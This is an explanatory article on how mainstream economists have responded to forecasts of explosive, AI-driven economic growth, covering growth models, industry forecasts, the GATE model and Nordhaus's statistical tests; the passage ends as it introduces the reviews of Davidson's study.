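# How mainstream economists have received forecasts of explosive growth from advanced AI

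## What explosive growth means and who has forecast it

Economists and AI researchers use "explosive growth" to mean output growing about ten times as fast as it does today, at 20 or 30 percent a year instead of 2 or 3. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson added machines that could take over human jobs to a textbook model of the economy and got growth of roughly that size. A few researchers have since studied the question at length. More recently, people who run or work at AI companies have begun to give such figures in public, sometimes for the next decade. Most economists doubt these forecasts, but part of the public argument comes from confusion over what the figures measure.

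### The measures and the modern record

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Rising prices can increase GDP even when the economy produces nothing more, so growth forecasts normally use real GDP, which is adjusted for inflation. GDP per person is GDP divided by population. Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of all countries' GDP. The growth rate is the percentage by which one year's output exceeds the previous year's.

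Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that isn't explained by the number of people working or the machines and buildings they use. Economists treat it as a rough measure of technology. A forecast of TFP is therefore different from a forecast of GDP. According to the economist Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a prominent sceptic about AI and growth, estimated in 2024 that AI would add at most 0.71 percent to TFP over ten years, or about 0.07 percent a year. *AI and explosive growth redux*, by Potlogea and Ho, reports his view as an increase in American GDP of under 2 percent over ten years. The GDP figure can be larger because firms that become more productive also invest in more equipment.

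In the richest economies, for which the United States usually stands in, GDP per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for some 150 years. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, takes this record as the main reason to expect more of the same. World output grows somewhat faster, at about 3 percent, because the population rises and because poorer countries adopt techniques that the rich ones already have. Such catching up also lies behind the fastest long spells of growth. Large economies have kept up 10 percent a year only in this way, and peak rates in East Asia in the twentieth century were near 12. No country at the technological frontier has sustained anything like that in peacetime. (Growth was far slower before the nineteenth century, so the steady 2 percent is itself a break with an older pattern.)

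### Rates and levels

Growth compounds. An economy that grows at a rate g reaches (1 + g)^T times its starting size after T years, and it doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. Small differences in the rate turn into very large differences in the level:

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
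| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 8.1 times | 66 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 15 times | 237 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | 2,620 times |

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. Becoming twice as rich sounds like a lot, but it takes only 4.7 percent growth a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times richer by the early 2040s and, if it continued, a hundred times richer by the mid-2050s. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling output by year 15 requires 6.1 percent a year for the remaining ten.

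This check is useful, but it applies to sustained growth, not to a single fast year. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues (2026) work out an "extreme" scenario in which American growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030. GDP in that year is still only 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, because the fast growth has barely begun. Someone can also expect 30 percent growth without believing that the economy will grow 2,620-fold. Davidson expects the models behind such forecasts to stop applying at some point, for example when the economy reaches physical limits.

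Elon Musk's statements of September 2026 show how easily a gain in the size of the economy can be mistaken for an annual growth rate. On 1 September, Musk told a meeting of G20 finance ministers that AI would probably increase the global economy by 20 to 30 percent, or $20 to $30 trillion a year, according to Bernama's *Musk Forecasts AI To Boost Global Economy By 20-30 Pct* (2026). Spread over ten years, that one-off gain would add roughly 2 or 3 percentage points to annual growth, about a tenth of what the same numbers would mean as a yearly rate. Eight days later, Musk wrote that AI and robots would "more than double" the global economy in less than ten years, according to Jeremy Phillips's *Musk Said AI Would Double the World Economy* (2026). Doubling in ten years requires growth of 7.2 percent a year. That would be the fastest decade in the history of the world economy, but still below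 every threshold for explosive growth in common use.

### Where authors draw the line

Davidson calls growth explosive when GWP rises by more than 30 percent in a year. Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, set the threshold at 20 to 30 percent. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, keep the 30 percent but also require GWP to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. This condition matters after a disaster, because an economy that loses a fifth of its output and then recovers has grown by 25 percent without exceeding its earlier peak. A participant in the debate in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* requires still more, with growth of at least ten times the average rate of the past century for at least a decade. Growth of 20 percent a year for a decade would raise output sixfold.

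The 15 percent threshold comes from a wager of August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet Moll and Andrew Ho that fast growth would come.

Ho staked $200,000 of that side's $240,000. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached as of a year earlier. Only humans count as persons, even if statisticians later decide to count AI systems. The four-to-one stakes imply a 20 percent chance of fast growth.

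These thresholds differ in more than size, because MacAskill's bet concerns US growth and Davidson's threshold concerns gross world product (GWP). The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output. If it grew by 15 percent while everyone else stayed at 3, GWP would grow by about 6 percent, so MacAskill's side could win the bet in a year when world growth was far below Davidson's 30 percent. Even if the United States kept growing at 30 percent while the rest of the world stayed at 3, it would need almost five years to reach half of world output, and GWP would then be growing at about 16 percent.

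The difference between total growth and growth per person matters less when growth is this fast. Population growth of under 1 percent a year is small compared with economic growth of 15 or 30 percent, though it explains much of the difference between 2 and 3 percent. The dates of forecasts matter a great deal. A person could consistently assign a 20 percent chance to one year of very fast American growth by 2033 and a 10 percent chance to 30 percent world growth by 2100, because these are different events.

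### The forecasts

Four of the best-known recent statements come from the AI industry. Moll and Imas quote three of them, from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the essay *Situational Awareness* in 2024; Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic. The fourth is Musk's forecast of December 2025, made in a post that the news site ForkLog reproduced.

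| Who and when | Figure | Horizon | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2001 | World output grows 45% a year and doubles every 18 months | No date | Result of a model |
| Davidson, 2021 | GWP grows more than 30% in a year | By 2100 | Forecast with a probability |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 30% a year "and beyond" | The decade ahead | Possibility |
| Musk, 2025 | Double-digit American growth | 12 to 18 months | Forecast without a probability |
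| Amodei, 2026 | 10 to 15% a year | No date quoted | Possibility |
| Douglas, 2026 | "Economic doublings" | The 2030s | Advice on what to expect |

A conditional forecast describes what would follow if the necessary AI arrived, while an unconditional forecast also accounts for how likely it is to arrive. Hanson's 45 percent is conditional and assumes, among other things, that computer prices halve every two years. It is an instantaneous rate, equivalent to 57 percent growth over a year. In 1998, Hanson also used historical growth trends to estimate when the world economy would switch to doubling every one or two years, with a median date of around 2025. Growth in rich countries is still near 2 percent, though Hanson attached large uncertainty to the date.

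Davidson gives a probability of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time, and more than one third that explosive growth follows if it does. Together these imply an unconditional probability of more than 10 percent for explosive growth. Elsewhere in the same study Davidson's figure is about 30 percent, so the 10 percent is best read as a lower bound. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at about even. Cotra was bolder, giving about 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100 for AI that drives world growth to 20 or 30 percent.

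Aschenbrenner and Amodei both say "could" without giving a probability, so a decade of 3 percent growth would not prove either of them wrong. Amodei's range also reaches only the lowest of the thresholds. Douglas goes further, advising people to include doublings in their picture of the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100 percent a year, but the words they quote don't specify how long each doubling would take. Two doublings in a decade would require growth of 15 percent a year, three would require 23 percent, and only a doubling every year would require 100 percent.

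Musk's forecast is the easiest to check. He wrote that double-digit growth was "coming within 12 to 18 months", a window that runs from late December 2026 to June 2027. He called triple-digit growth in about five years only "possible".

People who repeat a model's results often turn them into forecasts. Korinek and colleagues state that their scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them. The extreme scenario would put American GDP at $44.4 trillion in 2030, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, cited the figure in October 2026 and conceded that it sounded "very outlandish". The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) then presented it as a forecast that output could "nearly double", although a rise from $30 trillion to $44 trillion is 47 percent. Erdil met a similar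 problem with a later model, built with colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, that yields 30 percent annual growth under its default settings. Cunningham quotes Erdil as saying that this rate is not a personal prediction for the United States over the next ten years.

### Two explanations of the doubt

In 2001, Hanson anticipated that readers might reject such growth "out of hand" because it was so far from historical experience. In 2021, Davidson's list of open questions included why experts rule it out.

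One explanation is that economists are repeating an old mistake. Classical economists such as Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo wrote while the industrial revolution was getting under way in Britain, but failed to foresee the growth it would bring. On this account, today's economists also assume that growth can't exceed what they have known, and dismiss the forecasts because they sound absurd.

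The rival explanation is that economists are right about bottlenecks, which are tasks or inputs that stay scarce and hold back total output however cheap everything else becomes. If enough of them remain, very capable AI can coexist with fairly ordinary growth. Moll and Imas hold a view like this. They expect AI capabilities to keep exploding and see nothing in growth theory that limits growth to single digits, but they consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

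Asking economists to suppose the AI already exists helps to separate these explanations, since some may doubt explosive growth only because they do not expect such AI soon. Those who still doubt it should be able to name the bottlenecks they expect, and should raise their forecasts if told to assume those away too. An economist who rejects explosive growth because it seems strange would not have the same reason to raise their forecast.

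## The economic argument that AI could produce explosive growth

The argument has five premises:

1. Labour limits growth, because an economy can't turn output into workers as it turns output into machines.
2. AI and robots able to do all human work would remove that difference. Labour would become an accumulable input, one whose stock people can increase by reinvesting output.
3. New machines would no longer run short of workers to operate them, so the diminishing returns to capital would weaken or vanish.
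4. AI that does research would also make technology improve faster.
5. These processes would reinforce each other. Better technology raises output, the extra output pays for more machines, and the machines do more research.

### Why labour limits growth

A production function relates an economy's output to its inputs. The usual textbook form is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour and A is the level of technology, which economists measure as TFP. The exponent α is capital's share of income, about one third. If K and L both double, so does Y. If only K doubles, Y rises by 26 percent, because 2^(1/3) is 1.26.

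In the summary of his 2021 *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson illustrates diminishing returns with laptops. Giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would gain most from them would raise output. A second billion would help less, and after 10 billion, another billion would make little difference because laptops need people to use them.

Investment therefore can't sustain growth by itself. If people save a share s of output, and a share δ of the capital stock wears out each year, capital grows at the rate s(Y/K) − δ, where Y is output and K is the capital stock. With saving of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, capital keeps growing only while each unit of it yields more than 0.2 units of output a year. Each new machine pushes Y/K down towards 0.2, the level at which capital stops growing. Any further growth in output per person has to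 come from technology. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the relevant models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) report that technology has made workers in developed countries about 2 percent more effective each year.

Population used to grow with output. More food allowed more people to live, and more people had more ideas, including ideas for producing more food. Davidson calls this the ideas feedback loop and uses it to explain why growth sped up over the past 10,000 years. From about 1880, people in richer countries had fewer children even as they became wealthier. That broke the loop, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate.

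Michael Kremer's 1993 study of five isolated regions supports this account. The regions' ranking by population in 10,000 BCE exactly matches their ranking by technology in 1500. But five regions are a small sample. Most papers on long-run growth also emphasise a one-off change in how people produced things around the industrial revolution, and Davidson concedes that those theories give less reason to expect AI to speed growth up again. The rest of the argument does not depend on the ancient history, however, because it also works in models that economists built to explain growth since 1900.

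### Workers made from output

If machines can do everything workers do, the production function changes. Trammell and Korinek start with the simplest case, in which machines and people are perfect substitutes:

Y = AK + BL

A and B now stand for the productivity of machines and of people. As machines accumulate, the human term becomes negligible and the equation approaches Y = AK. The Cobb-Douglas function approaches the same limit as machines take over labour's tasks, because α rises towards 1 and the exponent on L falls to zero. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also reach this limit, using a model built from separate tasks. At the limit, doubling the number of machines doubles output, however many there already are.

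In Davidson's account, explosive growth requires AI that can replace people in most jobs, including scientific research, starting businesses and running factories. Software that did all office work would not be enough if the economy still needed people to build data centres.

Trammell and Korinek describe one weaker version. If machines can make more machines without human help, the capital stock can grow fast even if making consumer goods still requires people. Consumption then grows at α times the growth rate of capital. If α is one third, capital growth of 30 percent a year would give consumption growth of about 10 percent.

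Hanson's model and later ones imply that if wages keep rising, even expensive robots will eventually pay for themselves. This suggests that full automation will come at some point, but gives little reason to expect it soon. If wages rise by 2 percent a year, a robot that costs ten times as much as the labor it replaces will take about 116 years to break even. Forecasts of full automation in the coming decades therefore depend on machines becoming much cheaper or more capable.

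### How fast machines reproduce

When Y = AK, output per unit of capital is always A. The growth rate of both capital and output is then

g = sA − δ

and nothing pulls it down as capital accumulates. With depreciation of 5 percent, the formula gives:

| Share of output saved | Output per unit of capital | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1/3 | 3.3% |
| 25% | 1/2 | 7.5% |
| 60% | 1/3 | 15% |
| 60% | 1/2 | 25% |
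| 25% | 1.4 | 30% |

The top row shows that an economy could automate every job and still grow about as fast as the world economy does now. Explosive growth also requires machines to build copies of themselves quickly, which takes a high A, a high saving rate or both. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is one third, a machine needs three years to build a copy of itself, even if people consume nothing in the meantime.

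An output-capital ratio of one third is only a starting point for estimating A, because today's capital stock does not include the workers who help produce that output. In an automated economy, the capital stock would include the machines that replace them, so A would be lower if those machines were expensive and higher if they were cheap.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a much faster estimate. It starts from a price of about $100,000 for the best humanoid robots, projects that costs will fall, and estimates that a robot would return 200 percent a year, paying for itself in about six months. If owners spent all the proceeds on more robots, the number of robots would double in months. Outside investors could speed up this growth until the market saturated. The first robots would earn high returns by doing work that is now expensive, but returns would fall as robots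 became common. The estimate is therefore better evidence about the start of a robot boom than about the growth rate of a whole economy.

The saving rate would also change, because people respond to returns. In Korinek and Suh's model, households choose how much to save, and growth under full automation settles at (A − ρ − δ)/η, where ρ measures impatience, δ is the depreciation rate and η measures how strongly people dislike uneven consumption over time. If A is one third, δ is 5 percent, ρ is 2 percent and η is 2, growth is 13 percent and households save 54 percent of output. If η is 1 instead, growth reaches 26 percent, but only because households save 94 percent of output.

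Whether actual households would behave similarly is uncertain. Automation moves income from wages to capital, and Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live on capital income save more than those who live on wages. But they also cite models in which retired people own most of the capital and are eager to spend it. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats sufficient saving as a separate condition for growth. Machines may be technically able to reproduce while the income they generate yields too little saving to finance building more of them.

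Land and natural resources also limit growth because people can't accumulate them. Trammell and Korinek add land to the Cobb-Douglas function with 5 percent of income, slightly more than natural resources now receive. Capital's share rises to 95 percent instead of 100. In the long run, output grows at the rate of TFP growth divided by land's share. TFP growth of 1 percent a year would give output growth of 20 percent, compared with 1.5 percent when capital's share is one third. The calculation assumes that land's share stays at 5 percent however much capital there is. If land is harder to replace with capital than the function assumes, land's share rises and the shortage of land eventually limits output.

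### When machines do the research

So far technology has improved at a fixed pace or not at all. Economists model its improvement with an idea production function. A common version, which goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, is

g_A = θ A^(−β) R^λ

where g_A is the growth rate of technology, R is the amount of research and θ is a constant. A positive β means that ideas become harder to find as technology advances. A λ below 1 means that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, for instance because they duplicate each other's work.

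The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research. If research effort grows at a constant rate, technology eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate of about one third for the economy as a whole, from work by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and colleagues. With that estimate, research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep technology growing by 1 percent. Rich countries have managed this by employing ever more researchers, which they can't do indefinitely if their populations stop growing.

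Machines could supply the researchers instead. In the simplest version, people are still needed for production, but machines do all the research and their number grows in line with output. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by 1 percent, which funds 1 percent more machine researchers, who improve technology by a further λ/β percent. If λ/β is greater than 1, each round of improvement is larger than the last and growth accelerates. If it is one third, the rounds shrink (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 and so on) and add up to 1.5, so automating research alone would raise long-run growth by half, far short of explosive growth.

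AI could still produce a burst of progress. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That stock's computing capacity has been doubling roughly every ten months.

The returns may also be higher than one third once machines do the research. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that the average ability of researchers fell as more people entered the field. Correcting for this raises the estimated ratio to about three fifths, and an AI company could avoid the decline in ability altogether by copying its best model. Returns have been higher in the industries that matter most to AI. The efficiency of computer chips has grown about five times as fast as the workforce researching them, which suggests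 a ratio near 5, provided that chip research hasn't benefited much from advances elsewhere. For software, the estimate is a little over 1.

These figures come from human research, and some theories of innovation imply that automating research would have much less effect. If experiments have to be done in sequence, adding researchers soon stops helping. If firms innovate for temporary profits, faster innovation shortens the time each firm has to earn them, which weakens the incentive to invest. Trammell and Korinek add that AI research may need data that only a growing economy can supply, in which case even a million highly capable AI researchers would have to wait for it.

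### How the two loops combine

Better technology also pays for more capital, which the simple version left out. If capital grows in line with output, the production function implies that a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1/(1−α) percent. When machines do all the research, the condition for accelerating growth becomes

(λ/β) / (1 − α) > 1

With λ/β and α both at one third, the left side is 0.5, so growth doesn't accelerate. If machines also take over half of labour's tasks in production, capital's share, α, rises to two thirds and the left side reaches the threshold of 1. Any further automation of production then makes growth accelerate, even though the returns to research have not changed. As α approaches 1, growth accelerates even with very poor returns to research.

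Davidson makes the same point in terms of increasing returns, as do Erdil and Besiroglu. Doubling both factories and workers doubles output if technology stays the same, and more than doubles it if technology improves. This does little for growth while the number of people limits the supply of labour, but when the economy can build all its inputs, including labour, each expansion makes the next one easier.

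Accelerating growth is different from explosive growth in the sense of 20 or 30 percent a year. An economy with Y = AK and a fixed A could grow at a steady 30 percent, and an accelerating economy could take decades to reach 10 percent. An early version of Trammell and Korinek's survey also distinguishes two kinds of acceleration. The growth rate may rise without limit over an endless future, or it may rise so quickly that output becomes infinite on a definite date, which economists call a singularity and which is impossible in a real economy.

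### The 13 percent threshold

Growth may accelerate without full automation. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in software, computer hardware and other technologies support one another. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same economists about the results, reports that growth begins to accelerate once AI performs about 13 percent of the tasks in every sector, including research. The economists call any such acceleration explosive. Korinek, one of the four, now heads a research programme at the Anthropic Institute.

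A simplified calculation with the returns given above produces the same figure. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector, and the amount of AI labour depends on the number of computers, their efficiency and the efficiency of the software. The question is how much further AI labour a 1 percent increase in AI labour eventually produces through each channel:

| Channel | Further AI labour, in percent |
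|---|---|
| Better software (returns of 1) | 1 × f |
| Better chips (returns of 5) | 5 × f |
| Better technology elsewhere (returns of 1/3, then more capital) | 0.5 × f |
| More output, reinvested in computers | 1 × f |
| Total | 7.5 × f |

Growth accelerates when the total exceeds 1, which requires f to be above 13.3 percent. Chips account for two thirds of the total. In this simplified calculation, automating a given share of chip research adds five times as much to the total as automating the same share of ordinary production. In their column, Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at about ten. If chip research had the same returns as research in general, the threshold would rise to about 35 percent, so the 13.3 percent figure depends heavily on the chip industry's past record continuing.

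It depends even more on the Cobb-Douglas function, which Davidson and colleagues use to combine AI and human tasks. This function sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, at 1, so more AI work can always make up for a shortage of human work. With 13 percent of tasks automated, a thousand times as much AI work raises the combined labour input about 2.5 times, and a million times as much raises it 6 times. If the elasticity were 0.6, the combined input could rise by at most about 42 percent, however much AI work there was and even if people moved freely into the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, citing Jones and Christopher Tonetti's work on them, but argue that growth can still accelerate if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

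An economy just above the threshold could take many decades to accelerate dramatically, so crossing it would not bring 30 percent growth at once. In a simulation with all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere automated, output reaches a singularity within six years, but that simulation leaves out the bottlenecks. The parameters are also far from settled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), published five months later, lists estimating the acceleration condition with economic feedback as work still to do.

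### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI's model, described in the technical paper *GATE* (2025), has three linked parts. Investment in chips and research increases computing power, computing power determines what share of labour tasks AI can do, and automation raises output, some of which is reinvested in AI. A single planner chooses how much the world consumes and invests. The model's design allows for bottlenecks by making it more expensive to expand the capital stock quickly and by letting users include a resource in fixed supply.

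Tasks in GATE are complements, so the ones that only people can do limit the gains from automating the rest. The default setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, according to Potlogea and Ho. The model also leaves out one of the main sources of acceleration, AI's effect on general total factor productivity (TFP). AI research improves chips and software in the model, but it can't speed up progress in medicine or materials. Epoch AI's researchers held general TFP constant partly because letting AI raise it often sends output towards infinity, which makes the model hard to solve.

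Even so, growth in the default simulation can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires AI that can do about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho were surprised that these effects came so long before full automation.

The task equation helps explain the result. With an elasticity of 0.6, unlimited AI work on 30 percent of tasks can raise the combined labour input to at most 2.5 times its original level, if people move into the remaining tasks. The ceiling is 5.8 times at 50 percent of tasks and 21 times at 70 percent. Bottlenecks limit how large the economy can become at each stage of automation, but its growth rate depends on how quickly automation advances. An economy growing 20 percent a year would become 2.5 times as large in five years. Rapid automation can therefore produce very fast growth for a while, even with strong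 bottlenecks, but slow automation would spread the same gain over decades.

Potlogea and Ho also tried to slow growth in their model by adding three assumptions: investors were unsure how much AI could automate, developers captured only part of the benefit of their research, and workers could not change tasks. With all three, growth was 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it still became explosive around full automation.

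GATE has already performed poorly as a forecast. Its default simulation has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. It also puts the optimal investment in AI in 2025 at $25 trillion, about 24 percent of world output. Accounting for uncertainty and for benefits that investors would not capture reduces that to about 15 percent, still far more than was invested. Potlogea and Ho suggest several possible reasons for the gap, including expected regulation and the unknown cost of robots, and accept that investors may be accounting for something the model omits. The growth results depend on that investment, so they are better evidence about what automation could do under favourable conditions than about what will happen by a given year.

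### How standard these models are

These arguments combine existing growth theory with unusual assumptions about what AI can do. GATE's economic part adds automation to the Ramsey-Cass-Koopmans model, a standard account of how a society divides output between consumption and investment. The idea production function is also standard, and economists have used it to explain why growth stayed steady while the number of researchers rose.

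Several sceptics, including Moll and Imas, accept this. Charles Jones, whose 1995 model supplies the research equation, later worked with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones on the conditions under which automation could lead to a singularity. He and Tonetti now use the same kind of model to argue that bottlenecks will restrain explosive growth.

Although the models are standard, they may not be reliable under such different conditions. Economists tested them against a century in which people were still needed for nearly everything, and Davidson gives this as one reasonable ground for doubt. A model that fits 2 percent growth well may omit the factors that would matter most at 30 percent.

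## How economists have responded, from dismissal to engagement

Economists have responded to the prospect of explosive growth in four ways. Many have not considered it, because they assume in their models and forecasts that technology improves at a steady pace. Some have dismissed it without giving a reason. Others have argued against it, naming a constraint that would hold growth down even if AI became very capable. And some have modelled how fast the economy would grow if AI could do a given share of human work, without saying how likely that is.

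Papers are easier to sort this way than people, because several economists have responded in more than one way. A low forecast alone also does not show how an economist has responded. Someone who predicts 2 percent growth may have studied the case for 30 percent closely, or may never have come across it. The forecast is a dismissal only if its author addressed the case for explosive growth and rejected it without giving a reason.

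### The quiet years

Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer and leading economist, wrote in 1965 that computers would soon be able to do anything a person can do. He nonetheless expected "a continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity". Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, doubts that these beliefs are consistent, because machines that could do everything people do would probably make productivity grow much faster. Simon's formal model mainly concerned wages and profits, and it could not represent an economy in which capital rapidly becomes more productive and takes a rising share of income.

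Few economists seem to have responded to Hanson's 2001 model, and most may not have read it. When Nordhaus reviewed how economists had treated the idea, he moved from Simon to a handful of papers on automation published from 1998 onwards, and omitted Hanson. He found "remarkably little writing" on the subject in modern macroeconomics, and none of the automation papers he discussed produced runaway growth. One omission is weak evidence of how a paper was received, but it fits neglect better than the outright rejection Hanson had anticipated.

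Long-range forecasts from the same period also left out explosive growth. Davidson looked at papers that project world output to 2100 and found that most assume technology will improve at a constant rate and take the future labour force from outside projections, often those of the United Nations. Growth can't explode in such a model, however much AI advances. Nordhaus's climate model, DICE, also takes technological progress as given.

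John Fernald and Charles Jones were among the exceptions. In a 2014 paper for the San Francisco Fed, they made the conditional claim that "growth rates could explode" if capital replaced labour entirely. The newsletter Faster, Please! later quoted the remark.

Dismissal without argument is the hardest of the four responses to document, because people who find an idea silly rarely write papers about it. Charles Ferguson (2026), a technology investor who also invests in AI companies, accuses economists of "dismissing extreme scenarios" in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It*. He quotes no economist doing so, and he criticises those he names for their views on finance. Nordhaus wrote that empirical researchers had not taken unbounded growth seriously, and he gave their reasons: productivity growth had not accelerated, and the models that produced such growth assumed that research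 does not run into diminishing returns. The published record probably understates how often economists dismissed the idea in conversation, but it gives little support to the claim that dismissal was their main response in print.

### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus of Yale, who won the Nobel prize in 2018 for his work on climate, circulated a first draft of his paper in 2015. He warned economists that his account of AI would resemble science fiction, then tested it as a hypothesis against American data. He defined a singularity as growth of more than 20 percent a year.

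His model has two inputs. Labour grows slowly or not at all, while "information capital", such as computers and software, improves quickly. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. If it is below 1, scarce labour increasingly limits output, and growth in output per person eventually falls to zero however good computers become. If it is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate. If it is above 1, producers keep shifting from labour to information capital until output depends almost entirely on capital. Each unit of capital then yields more output every year, part of which pays for more capital, and growth accelerates without limit.

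Nordhaus simulated this last case with a constant labour force, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improved by 10 percent a year. Growth became explosive after about 70 years. Capital took nearly all the income, but the remainder grew so fast that by year 80 wages were rising by 200 percent a year.

He then asked which signs would appear in the statistics if the economy were on such a path:

| Test | What a coming singularity implies | What Nordhaus found | Verdict |
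|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1, with no reliable way to tell which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
| Capital per unit of output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
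| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising, though the share of computers had recently fallen | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Productivity growth outside information technology | Speeding up | No broad acceleration | Negative |

The last test deals with the complaint, common in Silicon Valley, that statistics miss the benefits of digital technology. If statisticians had understated how much computers improved, the industries that use them would have seemed to produce more and more from the same inputs, but no such trend appeared.

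The dates come from extending trends in a straight line. In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent when capital's share of income passes 80 percent. The share was around 40 percent in 2015, and if it rose 0.47 points a year, it would take about 85 years to reach 80 percent.

Nordhaus also looked for acceleration on the demand side, where growth would rise if consumers spent a growing share of their money on the goods whose production was improving fastest. In data on 89 kinds of consumer spending from 1929 to 2012, he found that spending had shifted slightly toward goods whose production was improving more slowly, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

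These results are good evidence that no acceleration had begun by 2015, but much weaker evidence about later decades, because the tests could detect only an acceleration already under way, not the effects of a technology that did not yet exist. Extrapolating a straight line is also an odd way to date a process that is supposed to accelerate, and Nordhaus himself called the exercise primitive.

Nordhaus published the paper in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021. The data in the 2017 draft end before anyone had built a large language model, and recent spending on AI would matter most for the test of information capital. More importantly, economists have changed their view of what fast growth would look like. In the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues published in 2026, American growth passes 15 percent with capital's share of income at only 55 percent, up from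 40 percent six years earlier. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, and a low elasticity would stop such growth from lasting but need not prevent several very fast years. Nordhaus's 80 percent mark is specific to his simulation, and a capital share that has moved slowly so far offers little reassurance if it can rise by 15 points in a few years.

### Aghion, Jones and Jones

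In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones asked under what conditions automation would produce a singularity, and why it had not already done so. Their paper, published as a book chapter in 2019, is the clearest early case of conditional modelling, and it made the subject respectable among growth theorists.

In their model, output requires many tasks that substitute poorly for one another. Machines do a share of these tasks that rises over time, and people do the rest. Growth can stay steady even as the machines' share approaches 100 percent, because the few tasks left to people become the bottleneck.

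The arithmetic is simple enough to check. Suppose machines take over a fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year, workers move to the tasks that are left, and the elasticity of substitution is σ, which is below 1. In the long run, automation alone makes output per person grow at

θ / (1 − σ)

With σ at 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks every year gives growth of 2 percent, about what rich countries have had. A century of automation at that pace would not visibly accelerate growth. Growth of 15 percent would require automating 7.5 percent of the remaining tasks every year.

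If all production is automated, however, and technology keeps improving, growth accelerates endlessly, which the three economists called a Type I singularity. If all research is automated and existing ideas make new ones easier to find, output can become infinite on a definite date, which they called a Type II singularity.

Two economists later evaluated the chapter for The Unjournal, which publishes expert reviews of research. According to its *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philip Trammell called the chapter the best economics paper yet on what may be the most important subject in history, but thought the presentation played down the most radical results. One example implies that automating both production and research always leads to infinite output in finite time, and Trammell was surprised that the chapter never quite states this. He also found an error in one of the proofs,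 which the three economists corrected. Seth Benzell mainly objected that the model holds the saving rate constant. In some of his own models, automation reduces saving so much that output falls.

Sceptics have since cited the paper's result that automation can continue indefinitely without growth accelerating, while people who expect explosive growth cite its result for full automation. The two results are compatible, so citing one does not refute the other. The two sides disagree about whether automation will be fast or complete enough to make growth explosive.

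### The reviews of Davidson's study

Davidson's 2021 study presented the case for explosive growth directly to economists. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recruited outside reviewers for the study and published their comments.

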